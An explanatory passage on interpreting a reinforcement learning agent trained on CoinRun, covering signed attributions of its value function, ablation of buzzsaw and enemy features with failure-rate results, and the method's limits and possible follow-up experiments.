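To show that an agent uses information, researchers have to change that information and observe what happens. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did this inside an agent trained for about 2 billion steps to play CoinRun, where it had to dodge enemies and buzzsaws and collect a coin. The coin was the only reward, so the agent's value function estimated the discounted probability of finishing the level.

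Unlike the attention scores, their attributions had a sign. They divided the network at its third convolutional layer, where they could identify individual objects. If A(x) is the layer's activity for image x, and F is the rest of the calculation that leads to the value V(x), the attribution is

$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The calculation raises the layer's activity gradually from zero and records how much each part adds to the value or subtracts from it. The parts add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference from the value with no activity in that layer.

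Coins usually had positive attributions ("good news") and enemies had negative ones ("bad news"). The method also exposed mistakes. The network once mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin, which briefly raised the value from 95% to 98%. Another time, it mistook the agent's crouching figure for a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94% to 85%.

The sign of an attribution is not fully reliable. In one image, the feature that detected buzzsaws had positive attribution in one place and negative attribution right next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated objects cause this. If a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level and should together raise the value by 2%, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. In the second case, the wall gets negative attribution although it does no harm.

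They therefore tested two of the features by removing them. For each one, they edited the weights of the next layer so that the layer no longer responded to the feature, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. In a further test, they left the agent unchanged and made the buzzsaws invisible. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
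|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths from buzzsaws 34 times as common, while the rates of other failures hardly changed. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies increased deaths from those enemies 29-fold. Deaths from right-moving enemies rose too, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results show that the agent used each feature to avoid a particular hazard, which neither a saliency map nor a probe could have established.

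The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The edited agent still hit them much less often than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Repeating the edit could remove at most about half of the agent's ability to see buzzsaws without damaging its other skills. An edit that has no effect would therefore be weak evidence that the network doesn't use a feature.

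The method also depended on varied training levels. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed nearly all of those but just 62% to 64% of new ones. Their networks seemed to track the time left in a memorised level, partly from irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues found few interpretable features in these agents.

Such analysis is still not routine. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), which studies an agent that plays Minecraft, notes that methods for interpreting vision networks often fail on reinforcement learning agents that play from images. To study a behaviour, researchers must also recreate the game situation and the moves that led to it.

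Hilton and colleagues edited only the fully trained agent, so their results do not show the order in which it learned. Repeating the edits at earlier checkpoints could show whether an agent starts using information about hazards or coins first. CoinRun gives no penalty for dying, so a buzzsaw, like the pit in the two-route game, should lower the agent's expected reward only once the agent expects to reach the coin. Training an agent on a version with a penalty would show whether that order changes.

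McGrath and colleagues warn that changing a network's internal activity can push it into states it never encounters in normal play, so researchers running such an experiment should also remove unrelated features for comparison. An agent early in training that already dies in almost every level can hardly die more often after an edit. Short test levels with a single hazard or coin would let researchers measure a difference.
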